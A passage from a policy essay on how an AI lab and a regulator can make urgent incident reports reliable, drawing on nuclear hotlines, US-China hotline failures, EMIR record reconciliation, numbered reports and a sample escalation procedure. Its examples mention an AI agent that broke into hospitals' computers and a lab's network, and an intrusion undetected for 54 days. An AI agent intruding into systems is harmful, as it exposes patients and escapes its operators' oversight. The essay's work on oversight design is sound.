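In 1987 the two governments also agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices that exchange the notifications their arms control treaties require. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, report that the American centre serves 13 treaties and agreements and more than 50 foreign partners. Its staff and their Russian counterparts test the line between them "with human contact every two hours".

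According to the NRRC's description of its watch centre, officers work in three eight-hour shifts, follow written procedures and always have a Russian speaker among them. Each type of information that a treaty requires has its own format, with agreed wording and structure, so drafters do not have to invent a layout each time and computers can translate some of the messages. For urgent messages, the officers telephone the responsible agencies before preparing a written version.

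Fixed formats also save time before a message is sent. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notifications as essentially preauthorised, so nobody has to find a senior official to approve each one. If L's managers approve a reporting form in advance, its duty engineer can send a first report at night without waiting for lawyers to draft a letter.

A notice can reach the right government and still not reach the people who need it. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry that they were about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry. Russia's early warning system detected the rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate their "nuclear briefcases". Gottemoeller and Zhukov think that a notice sent through the Russian centre would have reached the right people. That is plausible,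 since the centre belongs to the defence ministry, but nobody knows why the original notice wasn't passed on. They also concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have helped prevent accidental escalation.

The Russian line still operates, though it has lost much of its traffic. After Russia suspended the New START treaty in 2023, officials expected the line's notifications to fall below a tenth of their 2019 level, according to Time, but both sides kept staffing their centres. A line can therefore pass every test while carrying very little information. Likewise, even if L promptly answers all of G's test messages, G cannot tell whether L is reporting its incidents.

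### When nobody answers

The military hotline between the United States and China has worked much less well. In March 2009, Chinese ships surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. "No one answered. It just rang," a former Pentagon adviser says in Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023). Officials from the two countries talked about 24 hours later.

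In February 2023, within hours of an American fighter shooting down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to China's defence minister. The line worked, but the minister refused to use it. China's defence ministry later explained that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

Routine tests had not predicted either failure. David Sedney, who negotiated the hotline agreement for the Pentagon, told Fortune that Chinese staff picked up test calls and thanked the Americans for holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders but never followed up. The agreement also gave the other side 48 hours or more to respond to a request for a call. The AI-incident channel the two governments announced in September 2026 could have the same problem unless the people who answer it have authority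 to discuss an incident.

Governments sometimes close their hotlines. The lines between North and South Korea were out of use in September 2026, when a mine injured three South Korean soldiers and a misunderstanding would have been especially dangerous. The UN secretary-general then called for the two countries to resume communications, including between their armed forces, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *UN urges inter-Korean hotline revival as DMZ tensions grow*.

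An AI regulator has less reason to refuse a call, since it wants the reports. But its duty officer may hesitate to say anything without approval, as the Chinese staff did, so G should authorise the officer in advance to confirm a report, pass it on and ask L questions. An engineer at L who has rung twice without an answer may wait until morning unless there is a set procedure for calling a deputy and then a different agency, with a fixed waiting time at each step.

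### What a second route is worth

Suppose L's reporting portal fails to reach anyone in time with probability 0.2, and a telephone call fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, both routes fail with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If one event can disable both, that probability is much higher, even though each route is as reliable as before.

| How the failures are related | Chance that both routes fail |
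|---|---|
| Independent | 2% |
| One shared cause disables both 8% of the time, and other failures are independent | 8.3% |
| The telephone fails only when the portal has failed too | 10% |

Weekends are an obvious shared cause of failure. If both offices close at weekends, the failure rates of 0.2 and 0.1 apply on working days, and urgent reports are equally likely on any day, both routes fail with probability 2/7 + 5/7 × 0.02, or about 30 per cent. Having one official who can be reached by telephone at weekends would reduce this a great deal more than adding a third office with the same hours, which would hardly help.

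The hotline's original telegraph circuit ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as a backup, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*. A farmer ploughing a field in Finland once cut the main line, and so did a manhole fire near Baltimore. From 1978 the two governments added satellite circuits and sent every test and real message over all the routes. This is safer than keeping an unused backup, which may have failed months earlier without anyone noticing.

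On 11 September 2001, the attack on the Pentagon cut the usual military link to Moscow while American forces were moving to a higher state of alert. The State Department's centre, in another building, still had a working line and told the Russians that the alert was not directed at them. For L and G, a portal and an email address on the same server count as one route, as do two telephone numbers that ring on the same desk. If an agent has broken into L's network, L may need a telephone and a copy of the contact list that don't depend on that network.

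### Comparing lists

Even with good routes, some records will differ without either side noticing. The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires financial firms to look for such differences in their records of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. The two firms in a contract, called counterparties, each keep their own record. If one has recorded a rate of 4 per cent and the other 5 per cent, they may not find out until a payment is due.

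For contracts that do not go through a clearing house, EMIR sets out three kinds of check:

1. **Confirmation.** The counterparties confirm the terms soon after the trade. Banks and other large users of derivatives have until the end of the next business day, and smaller non-financial companies have until the end of the second.
2. **Reconciliation.** They regularly compare the main terms and the current value of all their open contracts. They must agree in writing how they will do this before they make their first trade.
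3. **Dispute resolution.** They record each disagreement and how long it has lasted, and they need a special process for any that remains after five business days.

Large users compare records every business day if they have at least 500 open contracts with each other, weekly if they have 51 to 499, and quarterly if they have fewer. Firms must report disputes to the authorities if they involve more than 15 million euros and last longer than 15 days, according to Deutsche Bank's *European Market Infrastructure Regulation*.

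The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) publishes mismatch figures for a related duty, firms' reporting of derivatives to central databases called trade repositories. Usually, each side of a contract files a report. One test in ESMA's *Data quality dashboard for EMIR REFIT* (2025) counts open contracts that don't have reports from both sides. In ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), the share of such contracts fell from around 30 per cent in mid-2024 to about 10–12 per cent at the end of 2025. The share of reports without a counterpart fell by about as much.

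These figures concern reports to the repositories, so they do not show how often two firms disagree when they compare their own books. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* gives an older, lower figure of 40 per cent of reported swaps properly matched, though that may be a stricter test than having both reports.

ESMA credits much of the improvement to a common format, introduced in 2024, and to follow-up by national authorities. In one round, ESMA asked 18 authorities to contact 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported contracts had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases. When two firms report different numbers of trades, ESMA cannot tell in advance which one is wrong, so the authorities may have to question both. When G's list differs from L's, G should likewise check both sides, since its own clerk may have lost the report.

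L and G have far less to compare. In slides on its report, ESMA counted 184,000 reporting counterparties and an average of 35.6 million open positions, while a regulator may have a few dozen open incidents. But both counterparties know that they made a trade, whereas G may know of an incident only because L reported it. Comparing lists can therefore find a report that was lost in transit, but not an incident for which L never wrote a report, because neither list would include it.

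### Numbered reports

If L numbers its reports consecutively, G can find a missing one without checking L's list. For example, if G has reports 14, 15, 16 and 18, it can ask for 17. L needs a separate series of numbers for each regulator, because otherwise G would also see a gap whenever L reported only to H.

G notices the gap only when the next report arrives. If L files about once a month, a lost report 17 goes unnoticed for a month on average. L can shorten this delay by sending a statement every Monday with the highest number it has issued, even if nothing has happened, so that a missing statement also warns G of a problem. Some arms control notifications are similarly regular. The American centre's records, which Gottemoeller and Zhukov reproduce, show exactly seven notifications in each direction under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in every year from 2017 to 2022. If only six had arrived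 one year, the staff would have had reason to ask about the seventh.

G can't use the numbers to detect an incident that L never entered. If L investigates a break-in, decides to keep quiet and gives the next number to a different incident, the series has no gap. L can narrow this loophole by assigning a number as soon as an employee flags a possible incident. It would then have to account to G for every number, even if it only wrote "17, not reportable". A manager could no longer drop a case unnoticed, although an employee could still decide not to flag one. An incident that nobody at L has noticed would also be missing, as OpenAI's Medicare intrusion was for up to 54 days.

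### A complete procedure

The following procedure puts these arrangements together for urgent reports. It is an illustration, and L and G could choose other hours.

1. **Send.** L's duty engineer files the report through G's portal, with its number, version and hash and a telephone number that somebody at L will answer.
2. **Automatic receipt.** The portal replies within 15 minutes, repeating the number, version and hash. If it does not, L tries twice more and then goes to step 4.
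3. **Human confirmation.** Within four hours of filing, at any time of day, an official at G confirms that they have read the report.
4. **Telephone escalation.** If no confirmation comes by then, L rings G's duty officer. If nobody answers within 15 minutes, L rings the deputy, and after another 15 minutes a second agency that both have agreed on.
5. **Confirmation of the summary.** The official writes down in two or three sentences what happened, what is still uncertain and which office has taken the case. L confirms the summary or corrects it.
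6. **Monthly comparison.** On the first Monday of the month, L and G each send the other a list of all incident reports and commitments, with their numbers, versions and hashes. L adds the highest number it has issued. If a difference remains after five working days, it goes to a named manager on each side.

Each side should prepare its monthly list from its own files. If G only ticked off L's list, a busy clerk might approve entries without checking them.

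Suppose L files report 17, about the agent in the hospitals' computers, on a Friday afternoon, and two things go wrong.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday, 16:00 | L files version 1, which gives the number of patients as 40. |
| Friday, 16:01 | The portal returns a receipt, but sends its alert to the telephone of an official who left in the spring. |
| Friday, 20:00 | Nobody has confirmed the report, so L rings the duty officer, who finds it on the portal. |
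| Friday, 20:40 | The duty officer sends a summary and names the office that has taken the case. L confirms the summary. |
| Tuesday | L learns that the number is 400 and enters version 2 in its own register. An engineer emails the correction to the duty officer, who is now on leave, instead of filing it. |
| First Monday of the next month | L's list shows version 2 and G's shows version 1. G asks for version 2 and passes it to everyone who has the old one. |

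The misdirected alert caused a four-hour delay. Without the telephone call, staff would have found the report at nine on Monday, 65 hours after L filed it.

The misplaced correction does more harm, because no timer was running for a message sent outside the portal. G may have worked with the wrong number of patients for almost a month. L and G could limit this to a week by comparing the versions of unresolved incidents every Monday and leaving only closed ones for the monthly list. Marking every message with the version it relies on, as with commitments, would also help.

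### The costs

Staff time is the largest cost. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one desk around the clock takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or at least five allowing for holidays. That is reasonable for nuclear notifications but hard to justify for a regulator that receives a few urgent reports a month. Five officials taking turns on call by telephone from home would usually be enough, and several agencies could share them. The comparisons take less than one working day of G's time a month if each of 15 labs needs half an hour.

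False alarms also take up time, and they lead people to ignore real ones. If busy officials miss the four-hour limit for one report in ten, L makes one unnecessary call for every ten reports, which is tolerable. Waking the duty officer every night for a test would be much worse. L and G can run the daily test automatically, ask a person to answer once a week during office hours, and test the night number once every few months.

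The lists are also useful to attackers. A register of unresolved incidents may show which hospitals have unpatched security holes, and the contact list shows whom to impersonate. The monthly lists should therefore leave out descriptions and victims' names and use salted hashes. Even then, a stolen list reveals how many incidents L has had and how many are still open. L and G should limit who can read the full reports and keep those reports off any system that L's agents can access.
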